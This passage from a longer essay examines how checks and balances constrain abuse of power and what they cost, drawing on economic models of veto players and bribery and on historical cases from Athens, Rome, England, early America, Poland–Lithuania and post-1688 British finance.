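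He can make refusal less likely without replacing anyone, by making the abuse look lawful. Claus draws on the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff's work on the Nazi takeover of Germany in 1933. The Nazis moved step by step under cover of law, so their opponents never had one clear moment of outrage to organise around, and civil servants had no obvious reason to disobey. Each step looked more like the ordinary lawful order in the example, which officials hardly ever refuse.

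But if people obey mainly because they expect others to, one public refusal by a respected colleague could also persuade many of them to stop. Claus thinks the outcome depends largely on whether officials have a single obvious person to please, so he recommends dividing executive power among several people, as Switzerland has done for almost two centuries. He cites research that dictatorships run by groups of officers end sooner than other dictatorships. This is some evidence for dividing power, but juntas may fall for other reasons, and Hamilton's objection that a group can hide who is to blame still applies. Claus offers a legal theory with historical examples and does not measure how often officials copy one another. Still, his argument gives good reason to think that simply counting the people whose consent is required overstates the protection.

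### Do checks make politicians cheaper to buy?

Economists have also modelled the case where the veto players are branches of government. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) starts from the point that elections alone leave politicians some room to abuse their power. One such abuse is taking rents, which here means public money that politicians divert to themselves. Requiring the executive and the legislature to agree on policy helps if their interests conflict, because each then has a reason to block what the other would take. For example, if the president sets the taxes and the legislature decides how to spend them, a president gains little by raising more than the country needs, because the legislature controls the extra money.

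Two bodies protect voters only if each has the power to refuse the other. In a companion paper, *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), the same economists warn that badly designed separation can leave voters worse off through a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same public funds and none bears the full cost of what it takes. They also warn that the bodies may collude. The result therefore supports checks much more than it supports strict separation.

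Voters sometimes choose to remove checks on politicians, even though checks can limit what politicians take. In Venezuela, 72 per cent of those who voted in a 1999 referendum approved a constitution that abolished the second chamber and moved legislative powers to President Hugo Chávez. Ecuador's voters approved a similar change in 2008 with 64 per cent, and Bolivia's increased their president's powers in 2009 with 61 per cent. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, offer an explanation that does not assume the voters were mistaken.

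Their model has a poor majority and a rich minority. The voters first decide whether the constitution should include checks, and then elect a president and a legislator. The rich manage to organise with probability q, and whether they have done so becomes known after the election. If they have, they can offer bribes. The president, who comes from the poor majority, cares partly about money for himself and partly about his group's income.

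Without checks, the president taxes as much as he can, keeps an amount R for himself and gives the rest to the poor. He already has what he wants, so the rich cannot offer him a bribe that leaves them better off. With checks, the legislator would take away anything the president tried to keep, so he keeps nothing. The poor then receive all the revenue as long as nobody bribes him. But because he gets nothing from office, he values even a modest bribe highly, and if the rich are organised, they pay him to give less to the poor.

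Voters therefore have to weigh the certain loss of R against the risk that the rich will buy the president. When politicians care a lot about money, a bribed president gives the poor nothing, and the condition for dropping the checks is simple:

q > R / total tax revenue

For example, if an unchecked president would keep a fifth of the revenue, poor voters do better without checks whenever the chance of bribery is above 20 per cent. The formula is different when politicians care more about their own group, but a higher chance of bribery still makes voters more likely to drop the checks. If bribery is impossible, voters always keep the checks. In an extension of the model, greater inequality also makes poor voters more willing to give up the checks, because they have more to lose if the rich block redistribution.

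Acemoglu and colleagues add to their model an incorruptible judiciary that prevents bribery with probability s, which reduces the chance of a successful bribe from q to (1 − s)q. If the courts are good enough, voters keep the checks. A legislature's power to refuse a president is therefore worth more to ordinary people if something else stops the rich from bribing that president.

A similar problem could arise among the fifty officials. Requiring all of them to comply makes an abusive order hard to carry out, but it also lets a businessman stop a lawful inspection of his firm by bribing just one. If the inspection can go ahead despite five refusals, he needs to bribe six.

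The evidence from Latin America is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. In all three countries, the presidents who sought more power said that an oligarchy controlled the politicians, and Acemoglu and colleagues show that many scholars of the region describe events similarly. But they concede that the presidents did not explicitly argue in their speeches that checks make a president cheaper to buy. Many voters may simply have trusted a popular leader.

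The model also leaves out the danger Brandeis had in mind. It covers a single period, in which the president takes his share, distributes the rest, and the game ends. A real president who is free of the checks is still in office the next year, and he can use his new powers to deny voters any chance to restore those checks.

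## What did Athens, Rome, England and early America give up for safety from tyranny?

The citizens of Athens, Rome, England and the early United States all accepted rules that left them with less money, time or fighting power, because they feared that one man or a small group would otherwise take over the state. Some of these losses are fairly well known, but the benefits are harder to measure because nobody knows how many coups the rules prevented.

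### Athens pays its jurors

Athens became a democracy after a revolution in 508 BC. An Assembly open to every adult male citizen made the main decisions. The Athenians came to choose most officials by lot, including the members of the Council of 500, which prepared the Assembly's business, so a rich man could not buy his way into those posts. Almost every official served on a board with several colleagues, and for only one year, which was too short to build a following.

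In Athens, a jury of several hundred citizens, drawn from a pool of 6,000, heard an ordinary public case and voted without a judge to direct them. That many jurors were hard to bribe or frighten. Juries also punished officials for misconduct and could cancel a decree of the Assembly if its proposer had broken the law.

Poor citizens could not afford to lose a day's work, so Athens paid them to serve. According to the Foundation of the Hellenic World, the politician Cleon set a juror's pay at three obols a day, and members of the Council received five. Six obols made a drachma, roughly a skilled worker's daily wage, and 6,000 drachmas made a talent.

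Aristophanes, in *Wasps*, a comedy he staged in 422 BC, has a young man add up the city's bill for jurors in the hope of curing his father's passion for jury service. The son counts 6,000 jurors and a cost of 150 talents a year. That total implies that every one of them sat for 300 days:

- 6,000 jurors × 3 obols = 18,000 obols, or 3,000 drachmas, or half a talent a day
- half a talent × 300 days = 150 talents a year

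In Aristophanes' play, the son puts the city's revenue from tribute, taxes, mines and other sources at nearly 2,000 talents, so the jurors get about 7.5 per cent. His father is shocked that it is less than a tenth. The son says politicians pocket the rest and keep jurors poor on purpose, so that they will savage any enemy the politicians set them on. If that was true, paying citizens to act as a check had made them dependent on the people they were supposed to check.

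Historians generally treat the 150 talents as a maximum, because the courts closed for festivals and Assembly meetings and jurors earned nothing on days they did not sit. The revenue figure of 2,000 talents may also be too high. Xenophon, an Athenian writer of the next generation, gives at least 1,000 talents for the start of the war with Sparta in 431 BC. Athens had sharply raised its demands on its subject allies by 422, so 2,000 is possible, but a character who wants to show that jurors get a small share has a reason to exaggerate. If both figures are too high, the errors shift the jurors' percentage in opposite directions.

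| Average number of jurors sitting | Days a year | Cost in talents | Share of 2,000 talents | Share of 1,000 talents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 300 | 150 | 7.5% | 15% |
| 6,000 | 200 | 100 | 5% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 200 | 50 | 2.5% | 5% |

The lower rows use invented attendance figures to show how much the answer depends on them. The historian Thucydides reports that a warship's crew cost about a talent a month, so even the full 150 talents would have kept only about twenty of Athens's around 300 warships at sea for seven or eight months.

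Officials and the Assembly also cost money. The historian Hansen counts about 700 officials in fourth-century Athens. Paying each a drachma a day would have cost about 40 talents a year, slightly less than the Assembly cost in the 330s. Hansen doubts that the city still paid its officials by then, but Pritchard (2014), in *The Public Payment of Magistrates in Fourth-Century Athens*, argues that it did. Pritchard (2018) found that war was by far the city's largest expense between 430 and 350 BC.

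In 411 BC, after Athens had lost a huge expedition to Sicily, a group of wealthy conspirators used the war budget as an excuse to attack the democracy, proposing that public money be spent on the war alone. They first suspended the right to prosecute anyone who proposed an illegal decree, which removed the juries' power to stop them. A frightened Assembly then handed the government to 400 men, who ended pay for nearly all officials. The 400 fell within about four months. Sparta imposed a second oligarchy after it won the war in 404, and the Athenians overthrew that one too within about a year. They then made their permanent laws harder to change by requiring a separate panel of citizens to approve new ones.

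Later governments spent less on participation without abolishing it. After a costly campaign in Euboea in 349/8 BC, Athens could no longer pay jurors as usual. *The Rates of Jury Pay and Assembly Pay in Fourth-Century Athens* argues that the declining value of jury pay gradually made juries less diverse, because men with grown children to mind the farm could still afford to serve while others stayed away. A city can therefore keep the same official number of jurors but lose some of the protection of having a cross-section of the people serve.

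The Athenians may have given up more in fighting power than in money. In 406 BC their fleet beat the Spartans at Arginusae, but a storm kept it from rescuing the crews of wrecked ships. The Assembly condemned eight of the generals to death and executed the six who had come home. The next year, under other generals, Athens lost almost its entire fleet and with it the war. In the fourth century, the orator Demosthenes complained that King Philip of Macedon, who went on to defeat Athens in 338 BC, could decide alone and in secret, while the Athenians had to debate their plans in public.

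Ober, in *Learning from Athens*, nevertheless argues that mass participation made Athens stronger. The Greek world had about 1,000 city-states, broadly alike in culture and resources, that experimented with different constitutions, and failure could be disastrous. In at least a quarter of the better-documented cases, enemies sacked the city or killed, enslaved or expelled its population. Athens outdid its rivals on every measure Ober uses, including public buildings and how widely other cities accepted its coins. He also finds that, over 300 years of Athenian history, increases in participation came before increases in the state's capacity.

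His explanation is that ordinary citizens knew useful things, and Athenian institutions brought that knowledge together. For example, when the Assembly voted in 325 BC to set up a naval station in the Adriatic, it gave tasks to some 14 public bodies. A board chosen by lot had to get the ships ready, and the Council met on the dock until the fleet had sailed. The first three captains to bring their ships there won golden crowns, while anyone who neglected his duty faced a fine of 10,000 drachmas. Hardly any of these people were professionals. But the Athenians made an exception for command in war. They elected their generals instead of drawing lots, and let them serve repeatedly.

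Ober's evidence strongly suggests that a state can pay thousands of amateurs to govern without being ruined, but it is weaker evidence that the payments caused Athens's success. Athens also had silver mines, a large territory and, for much of the fifth century, an empire that paid tribute. Ober has constitutional information for only about 200 cities, and he finds that some democracies did much better than others. According to SIOE, an association of economists who study institutions, he estimates that consumption per head roughly doubled in the Greek world and tripled in Athens between about 1000 and 323 BC, but Athens was a democracy for less than a third of that time.

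Athens also had a lot of participation but few vetoes. Once a majority of the Assembly had voted for a fleet, no second chamber or president could block it. Athens is therefore better evidence of what a state gives up by involving many people than of what it gives up by requiring several separate bodies to agree.

### Rome's consuls and dictators

The Romans relied on officials who could stop one another. According to Roman tradition, they expelled their last king in 509 BC and gave most of his power to two consuls, who served for a year and could veto each other's actions. They later added tribunes, eventually ten, whom the common people elected. A single tribune could veto almost any official act inside the city. None of these officials drew a salary, so the checks cost the treasury very little, but they caused deadlock and sometimes hurt Rome in battle.

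The Romans usually avoided rivalry between the two consuls by sending them to different fronts. In 216 BC, however, the consuls Paullus and Varro combined their armies against the Carthaginian general Hannibal and commanded on alternate days. According to the Greek historian Polybius, Paullus thought the open ground near Cannae too favourable to Hannibal's cavalry, but Varro offered battle when his turn came. Hannibal surrounded the larger Roman army and destroyed it. The Roman historian Livy put the dead at about 48,000, and Polybius put them at about 70,000.

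Divided command may not have been why Rome lost the battle. Polybius had reason to blame Varro because he was a friend of Paullus's grandson, but the Senate thanked Varro afterwards and gave him further commands. Adam Smith, quoted at length in *Writings on Standing Armies* (Womersley, 2020), thought it mattered more that Hannibal's troops had been fighting for years while Rome's were still a militia. The Romans also kept electing two consuls every year and won the war.

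When disagreement was too dangerous, the Romans could use an emergency bypass, a rule that suspends normal checks for a limited time or purpose. On the Senate's advice, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a particular crisis. The dictator had no equal colleague, and the other officials had to obey him. He had to resign once he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. In Livy's account, the Romans called Cincinnatus from his plough in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, and he resigned on the sixteenth day.

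Appointing a dictator, which bypassed Rome's normal rules, did not always bring quicker action. The year before Cannae, the dictator Fabius Maximus cautiously avoided a pitched battle and wore Hannibal's army down, which infuriated many Romans. When his six months ran out, command returned to ordinary consuls under the normal rules, which helped to bring on the disaster at Cannae.

Romans appointed dictators dozens of times over three centuries, often just to hold an election, and none of them kept power. They stopped after 202 BC. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office in 82 BC, just after taking Rome with his own army. The law that appointed him set no time limit and gave him the task of rewriting the constitution. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Womersley gives figures of about 1,500 names on the lists and some 9,000 dead. Sulla weakened the tribunes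 and then resigned, but he had shown that a general could take Rome by force and use the dictatorship to kill his enemies and change the constitution.

Julius Caesar won a civil war that began in 49 BC and accepted the dictatorship for longer and longer terms: first for a few days, then a year, then ten years and finally, in early 44 BC, for life. Senators murdered him a few weeks later. The consul Mark Antony then had the dictatorship abolished, but that did not save the republic. The first emperor, Augustus, ruled without the title by holding a tribune's powers and the command of most of the army at the same time.

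Sulla and Caesar got their power from armies that would march on Rome for them. Being named dictator afterward made their victories look lawful. The more damaging exceptions had come earlier, when Romans let generals keep their commands for years. Fear of invading northern tribes led them to elect Gaius Marius consul five years in a row, against the usual rules, and Caesar commanded in Gaul for nearly a decade. Womersley explains that soldiers of the earlier republic typically wanted to collect their pay and go home, whereas continuous service in the first century BC tied soldiers closely to their generals. The six-month limit on dictatorships probably worked for so long because a dictator who ignored it would have had trouble finding anyone to help him.

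Vetoes did not reliably stop ambitious generals either, since a single friendly tribune could veto measures against them. Ancient writers report that Caesar paid off the huge debts of the tribune Curio, who then blocked attempts to replace Caesar in Gaul. When the Senate overrode the vetoes of two other friendly tribunes in January 49 BC, Caesar invaded Italy, claiming to defend the tribunes' rights.

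### England argues about its army

A militia is a force of civilians who serve as part-time soldiers. It is the closest precedent for a human requirement, because a ruler who has only a militia needs much of the population to turn out for him and cannot easily use it to crush the people it comes from. Professional soldiers fight better but depend on whoever pays them, so a country that chooses a militia gives up some fighting power for safety from tyranny.

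The English had reasons to fear professional soldiers. In 1653 Oliver Cromwell used the army that Parliament had raised against the king to drive out Parliament itself, and James II later kept a large army in peacetime. As Womersley recounts, the Bill of Rights of 1689 therefore banned a standing (permanent) army in the kingdom in peacetime without Parliament's consent. When William III made peace with France eight years later, he expected the war to resume and wanted to keep at least 87,000 experienced soldiers.

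*An Argument, shewing that a Standing Army is inconsistent with a Free Government* (1697), by Trenchard and Walter Moyle, insists that no country has ever kept both a standing army and its freedom. It gives the example of Pisistratus, who persuaded his fellow Athenians to let him have fifty bodyguards and used them to make himself tyrant. The pamphlet proposes a militia of property owners instead. It argues that they have something to defend, while a hired soldier has only his sixpence a day, which an enemy could also pay him.

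Supporters of the army answered that 20,000 soldiers could not enslave a populous nation, and that Parliament could always refuse to pay them. Trenchard thought far fewer than 10,000 would be enough, since the people would have no organised force to resist them. He argued that if Parliament refused to pay, the army could take the money. A king could also stop repaying the state's creditors and live on the taxes already coming in, and he pointed to the reign of Charles II, who had suspended such payments in 1672. Because Trenchard believed that most people do as much harm as they can, he preferred to take the weapons away in advance.

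Daniel Defoe, who later wrote *Robinson Crusoe*, replied the next year in *An Argument Showing, That a Standing Army, With Consent of Parliament*. He found a contradiction in the case for the militia. A militia good enough to beat a foreign invader could also stop the king's small army of 6,000 from enslaving England. If it couldn't, it was useless, and the country needed professional soldiers to defend it.

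One possible answer for Trenchard is that professionals already assembled near London under one command might defeat a much larger militia before it could gather. But he did not really answer Defoe's other point, which was military. England's defence depended on keeping France out of Flanders, and the king could not order the militia abroad. Defoe recalled that in 1672 the French had taken sixty fortified Dutch towns in six weeks. Allies who needed help that quickly could not wait for England to raise an army.

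A militia did not always protect freedom either, because armed citizens can be as obedient as anyone else if their officers belong to one party. Defoe described a disputed election of London's sheriffs in 1682, when the city's part-time soldiers occupied the Guildhall and shut out the voters who supported the winning candidates. He could not remember professional soldiers ever doing anything like it.

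Defoe trusted in Parliament's control of money. Charles I had to dismiss an army in 1639 because he could not pay it, and Charles II let Parliament disband his for the same reason. Defoe admitted that James II was an exception, since James managed his revenue well enough to maintain an army without asking Parliament for more. The power to refuse money is therefore useful only if the ruler has to keep asking for it.

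Parliament mostly sided with Trenchard at first. In 1698, according to Womersley, the House of Commons voted to shrink the army to its size in 1680, when Charles II kept at most 7,000 soldiers in England. William also had to give up the Dutch guards he had brought in 1688. The peace lasted less than five years, and England had to rebuild its army. During the next war, which ended in 1713, it kept an average of about 93,000 soldiers and 43,000 sailors and paid for them partly by adding to the public debt. Some historians think disarming encouraged Louis XIV to take risks, but he had other reasons for going to war, including the disputed succession to the Spanish throne.

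Later writers increasingly rejected relying on a militia alone. In *Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith treated soldiering as a trade like any other, in which people improve with daily practice. He thought the habit of prompt obedience mattered even more than skill with weapons. In his view, a civilised country that relied on a militia would always be in danger of conquest, and a professional army was the best solution. AdamSmithWorks' *Guidebook to the Wealth of Nations* notes that it was also the most expensive.

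Smith accepted that armies had destroyed free governments, and gave Caesar's and Cromwell's as examples. But he thought an army was less dangerous when the sovereign was its general and the leading landowners were its officers, because they had the most to lose from a revolution. He also thought a secure sovereign could tolerate more criticism, having less to fear from it. This arrangement would have done little to reassure anyone who feared the sovereign or the landowners themselves.

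He also noticed that a militia that stays in the field for several campaigns turns into a standing army. It becomes better at fighting, but its members no longer have other lives to go back to, which is what had made it safe. Something like this happened in England during the Seven Years War. The historian Edward Gibbon, who served as a militia captain from 1759 to 1762, found that long service far from home had given militiamen the outlook of professional soldiers. The government ended up with a second army that was, as Womersley quotes him, "more costly and less useful than the first".

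### Permission for a year, money for two

Parliament meanwhile had kept professional soldiers dependent on it by authorising peacetime courts martial only for short periods. English law had previously given officers no power in peacetime to try deserters or mutineers by court martial, since desertion was in principle just a breach of contract. In March 1689 a regiment at Ipswich mutinied in favour of the exiled James II. Parliament responded with the Mutiny Act, which allowed courts martial but expired after about seven months. Later acts usually ran for a year.

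The king therefore had to summon Parliament regularly if he wanted a legally disciplined army, and he also needed it to vote the soldiers' pay. The Mutiny Act may have been a weaker control than the vote on pay. Parliament let the act lapse for more than three years after 1698 and the remaining army stayed together, but it probably would have fallen apart without pay.

The yearly vote soon became routine. Opponents still made speeches against any peacetime army, such as one in the Commons in 1738, preserved in British History Online's *Second Parliament of George II*. Womersley reports that the Jacobite politician William Shippen voted against the army's funding every year. By the 1750s, though, hardly anyone expected Parliament to disband the army. An annual vote that always passes may still restrain a government, because the government knows what would happen if it gave Parliament a strong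 enough reason to refuse.

The American framers borrowed the idea. They let Congress raise armies but not fund them for more than two years at a time. Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years, so no House can fund an army far beyond its own term. In Federalist 26, Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to debate repeatedly, in front of the voters, whether the country needed an army. The limit does not apply to the navy, which is much less able to occupy a capital.

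The Convention rejected a stricter proposal from Elbridge Gerry to cap the size of the peacetime army. Many delegates had lived through a war that Americans nearly lost because they feared a standing army.

### The American militia at war

Congress began the War of Independence with short enlistments and relied heavily on the militia, partly because it distrusted permanent armies. On 15 September 1776 the British landed at Kip's Bay on Manhattan, and the Connecticut militia there fled. Ten days later George Washington wrote to Congress that depending on militia was "resting upon a broken staff". He complained that the men came from domestic life, were unused to discipline, and went home when they felt like it, which encouraged his other soldiers to do the same. He wrote that, if asked under oath, he would say the militia had done more harm than good.

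Washington thought the political danger from a standing army was remote, while the lack of one would certainly ruin the country. When he made this argument, Congress had already agreed to recruit 88 battalions for the rest of the war, though it struggled to fill them. Hamilton, who had served on Washington's staff, wrote in Federalist 25 that trusting in the militia "had like to have lost us our independence".

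The militia was more useful than these complaints suggest. It suppressed loyalists in areas the British had left and made foraging dangerous for British troops. At Cowpens in 1781, the American commander asked his militia to fire only a couple of volleys before withdrawing behind the regulars, and he won. The militia did well at tasks that suited part-time soldiers, but it could not replace a regular army.

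When peace came, the old fears returned, and in 1784 Congress cut the army to about eighty men to guard military stores. In 1791 a confederacy of Native American nations destroyed a hastily assembled force of regulars, short-term recruits and militia in what is now Ohio, killing more than 600 of them. Congress then paid for a larger professional force, which defeated the confederacy in 1794. In 1792 Congress also required nearly all white men between 18 and 45 to enrol in the militia and buy their own muskets, but the law set no national penalty for disobeying, and many men ignored it.

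During the War of 1812 with Britain, several New England governors who opposed the war refused to send their militia. In October 1812, at Queenston on the Canadian border, New York militiamen stayed on their own side of the river and watched the British defeat the Americans who had crossed. They said that the law did not oblige them to fight outside the country. A general would have considered this a disgrace, but someone who wanted to make wars of conquest difficult, as Mason had in 1787, would have thought the militia was working as intended.

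The refusal did not help the country defend itself. On 24 August 1814 about 6,000 Americans, most of them militia, faced some 4,500 British regulars at Bladensburg, a few miles from Washington. Most of the militia soon fled. A few hundred sailors and marines held out longer, but the British entered the capital that evening and burned the Capitol and the President's House.

Poor leadership deserves much of the blame. The Secretary of War had not believed the British would attack Washington, and the Secretary of State rearranged some of the troops without telling their general. Three weeks later, militiamen behind earthworks helped save Baltimore. But at Bladensburg the United States had the larger force, on its own ground, and lost its capital in a day. After the war Congress kept a peacetime army of about 10,000, much larger than before the crisis with Britain, and relied on volunteers as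 well as regulars in later wars.

### The cheaper safeguard

Both countries thus settled on professional soldiers whom the legislature has to keep paying. In the terms of the previous section, they stopped relying on the cooperation of thousands of ordinary people and relied instead on a single strong veto player, the legislature. This saved a great deal of fighting power, because a yearly vote takes some of a legislature's time but does not make soldiers worse at their jobs.

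Relying on the legislature's control of army pay also gives up the militia's immediate protection. A militiaman can refuse to fight on the morning of the battle, while a legislature that stops paying may wait months for any effect. Trenchard's objection still applies, since a disloyal army might not wait for its wages. Cromwell's soldiers expelled Parliament while it still controlled the money. Control of pay works when officers already accept the legislature's right to decide, or when, as Smith hoped, they have their own reasons to protect the constitution.

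Congress used the safeguard in 1877. Democrats in the House wanted to stop the President from using soldiers to support Republican governments in the South, and Congress adjourned without funding the army for the coming year. Soldiers went unpaid from July until November, but they stayed at their posts, fought a war against the Nez Perce and helped put down a national railway strike.

The Democrats got what they wanted the following year, when Congress attached the Posse Comitatus Act to the army's funding. The act forbids using the army to enforce the law except where the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it, and it is still one of the main American limits on using soldiers as police. At the time, the act also made it harder to protect Black citizens in the South, whose white opponents were using violence and fraud to take away their vote.

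## Why did Poland–Lithuania's veto weaken it while Parliament strengthened Britain?

Around 1690 the kings of England and of Poland–Lithuania had to keep asking their parliaments for money. The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest states in Europe, covered most of present-day Poland, Lithuania and Belarus and part of Ukraine. Its nobles elected the king, who could not make laws without the consent of their parliament, the Sejm. A century later Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country, while Britain, whose king still depended on Parliament, was one of the strongest powers in Europe.

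People often cite Poland to argue that checks ruin a country and Britain to argue that they strengthen one. The two parliaments voted in very different ways, but the countries also had many other differences.

### How one deputy could end a session

Polish nobles regarded one another as equals. They concluded that a majority had no right to overrule even one region's deputy, so everything the Sejm did needed unanimous consent. By the late seventeenth century the *liberum veto*, Latin for "free veto", worked like this:

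1. Nobles in each region met in a local assembly and elected deputies, often with binding instructions.
2. The Sejm met, ordinarily every two years for six weeks, and negotiated laws and taxes. It treated everything it agreed in one session as a single package.
3. At any point a deputy could call out *Nie pozwalam*, "I do not allow it".
4. If his colleagues could not talk or frighten him out of it, the session ended and the whole package lapsed, including laws that nobody opposed.
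5. The country carried on with its old laws and old taxes until the king called another Sejm.

The fourth step, which made the laws stand or fall together, caused much of the harm. Deputies had previously vetoed individual laws. In 1611, for example, some measures failed while others passed. After the change, a deputy with a grievance about one local matter could also block the army's funding.

In 1652 Władysław Siciński, a deputy from Upytė in Lithuania, refused to let the Sejm continue past its legal time limit. The other deputies let his refusal end the session, which set a precedent. Histories often date the first full use of the veto to this session, although Siciński objected only to extending it. In 1669 Adam Olizar broke up a session in Kraków before its time had run out, and in 1688 a veto ended one before the deputies had chosen a speaker.

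Between 1573 and 1763 the Sejm met about 150 times and passed nothing at 53 of these sessions. The liberum veto caused 32 of the failures, about one session in five. The failures came mostly towards the end of the period, and might have been bearable if they had been spread evenly. Vetoes wrecked about half the sessions under King John III Sobieski (1674–96). Under Augustus II (1697–1733), ten sessions out of eighteen passed no laws. Under his son, Augustus III, only the session of 1736 passed any, so for more than a quarter of a century Poland–Lithuania could not legally change its taxes or enlarge its army.

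### Votes for sale

A foreign government that wanted to keep the Commonwealth weak needed the help of only one of the Sejm's roughly 180 deputies. If each deputy had a 1 per cent chance of being willing to take a bribe, the chance that at least one would take it was 84 per cent. Under majority rule, the same government would have had to buy or persuade about ninety deputies to stop a law.

Blocking a law with bribes also cost much less than passing one, because it took only one deputy, while passing a law required everyone's agreement. A bribed deputy was hard to expose, since he could say he was following his conscience or his region's instructions. In the first half of the eighteenth century, Russia and Prussia repeatedly paid deputies to stop measures that would have strengthened the state. Polish magnates did the same for their own purposes.

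The army suffered most. Augustus II, who also ruled Saxony, brought Saxon troops into the Commonwealth and levied illegal taxes to support them. Nobles rose against him in 1715. Tsar Peter the Great of Russia offered to mediate and sent soldiers, and on 1 February 1717 the Sejm approved a settlement in a single day. The organisers let hardly anyone speak, to prevent a veto, and the session became known as the Silent Sejm. The settlement limited the army to about 24,000 men, and its real strength was usually well below that. By 1740 Prussia, with far fewer people than the Commonwealth, had about 80,000 soldiers, and Russia had roughly 200,000.

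The Silent Sejm also ended Augustus's attempt to become an absolute monarch, the outcome the nobles' safeguards were meant to prevent. Those safeguards had protected both the nobles' own importance and the Commonwealth's religious tolerance, which was unusual in the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, when religious wars devastated much of Europe. But the main threat to Polish liberty in the eighteenth century came from abroad, and checks on the king did nothing to stop it.

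Reformers tried to get round the veto with a confederated Sejm, a session that declared itself an emergency union of nobles and decided by majority. Like Rome's dictatorship, it suspended normal rules in an emergency, but it removed a minority's right to refuse rather than putting one man in charge. Between 1764 and 1766, under the new king, Stanisław August Poniatowski, the reformers introduced a general customs duty and majority voting on most economic and tax questions. Frederick II of Prussia responded to the duty by placing a toll post with cannon on the Vistula, Poland's main trade route, and taxing Polish barges until the Poles gave the duty up.

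Russia stopped the political reforms more directly. In 1767 its ambassador, Nikolai Repnin, had soldiers seize four prominent opponents and take them to Russia. The Sejm then adopted "cardinal laws" that protected the liberum veto on important matters, and Russia guaranteed them. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of the Commonwealth's territory.

Another confederated Sejm, which sat from 1788 to 1792, abolished the veto in the Constitution of 3 May 1791. A group of magnates who opposed the constitution asked Russia for help, and Russia invaded in 1792. Russia and Prussia made a second partition in 1793, and a third partition in 1795 took the remaining territory.

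Russia and its partners avoided the unanimity rule when they needed the Sejm to give land away. The sessions that ratified the first two partitions were both confederated, so no single deputy could stop them with the veto that had often blocked money for the army. At Grodno in 1793, Russian soldiers surrounded the building, the deputies sat in silence, and the presiding officer counted their silence as consent.

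### Why lenders came to trust Parliament

England's kings had a different problem before 1688, because people with money did not believe their promises. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) describe a loan of nearly £100,000 that James I raised in London in 1617, for one year at 10 per cent. After a year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal, and insisted that the lenders renew the loan. He then stopped paying interest. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8 per cent without asking the lenders, who got their money back only in 1628.

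In theory, a king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay. North and Weingast argue that war weakens this reason. A king who may lose his throne next year gains a lot by keeping the money now and has little reason to care what lenders will charge him in ten years. Kings also needed to borrow most during wars. No English court could reliably force the king to repay, since he could dismiss the judges.

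Lenders charge for this risk. Suppose a merchant can safely earn 4 per cent elsewhere and thinks there is a probability p that the king will repay nothing at the end of the year. He needs an interest rate r that satisfies

(1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.04

If the chance of default is 5 per cent, a lender must charge about 9.5 per cent interest. If it falls to 1 per cent, he can accept 5.1 per cent. A king therefore pays more interest if nobody can force him to repay.

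After the revolution of 1688, which replaced James II with William III and Mary II, the king could no longer change the terms of a loan by himself. Parliament had to agree to any new tax, and it gained the right to check how the government had spent the money. When Parliament authorised a long-term loan, it usually passed a new tax with it and reserved the proceeds for the interest, so the king could not legally spend them on anything else. In 1698 Parliament added a general fund to cover any shortfall in these taxes.

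The Bank of England added another safeguard. A group of lenders founded it in 1694 to make the government a large loan. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government missed its interest payments, the Bank might have to stop its own payments, and the government would lose its best source of new money. The founders worried that they would not find enough subscribers, but they raised a third of the money on the first day and all of it within two weeks.

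| Year | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6 to 30% (small short-term loans) |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

The government's debt rose from 2 or 3 per cent of national output in 1688 to about 40 per cent in 1697, and by 1720 it was roughly equal to a year's output. Annual spending grew more than fourfold between 1688 and 1697, mostly to pay for the war against France. North and Weingast conclude that lenders would not have risked so much unless they trusted the new arrangements.

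Parliament could have cheated the lenders itself. North and Weingast think it did not, partly because it represented the wealthy people who had lent the money, and partly because other institutions could block it. The Crown proposed spending, the Commons granted it, the Lords assented, and judges whom the king could no longer dismiss at will enforced the resulting contracts. Repudiating the debt required a new law, so all the same veto players would have had to agree again.

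Both constitutions therefore made existing laws hard to change. In Britain, a majority could first enact a promise to lenders and a tax to pay them, and the system then protected both. The Polish settlement of 1717 had a similar effect on a much smaller scale. It gave the army regular taxes that the nobles could not easily cut, but the veto also made those taxes hard to increase.

### How much of this was due to 1688?

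Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, dispute the effect on interest rates. They find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates also tended to move with Dutch rates, which suggests that something besides Parliament was affecting both. Britain paid no less to borrow than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier paper with the same title as North and Weingast's, they had reported that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British debt rose in the decades after 1688.

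The early loans also make the fall in rates look steeper than it was. North and Weingast start from 14 per cent in 1693 and 1694. But the loan of 1693 was mostly an annuity that ended when the lender died, and one of the loans of 1694 was a lottery that paid out for sixteen years. The yearly payments on both included repayment of capital as well as interest. A loan of £100 repaid at £14 a year for sixteen years carries an interest rate of a little under 12 per cent, which was still expensive.

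In *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, Cox (2012) summarizes another criticism, that the most important reforms came gradually and had begun before 1688. He still considers the revolution a turning point, but he credits different constitutional reforms from those North and Weingast chose.

These criticisms weaken the claim that lenders immediately rewarded the new constitution much more than they weaken the claim that it helped Britain fight. For a country at war, being able to borrow at all can matter more than the interest rate. Even if the 1688 revolution did little to lower interest rates before the 1720s, the government increased its debt sixteenfold in nine years, and nothing comparable had happened under the Stuarts. However, lenders may have trusted the taxes rather than the constitution.

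The historian John Brewer makes the case for the taxes in *The Sinews of Power* (1989). He describes an administration that grew from roughly 2,500 full-time staff in 1690 to more than 8,000 in the early 1780s. Its most impressive branch collected the excise, a tax on goods such as beer, salt and soap. Excise officers had to pass a test in arithmetic and measurement. They regularly gauged brewers' vats and recorded the results in books that a supervisor checked. Their superiors moved them between districts so that they would not become too friendly with the people they taxed.

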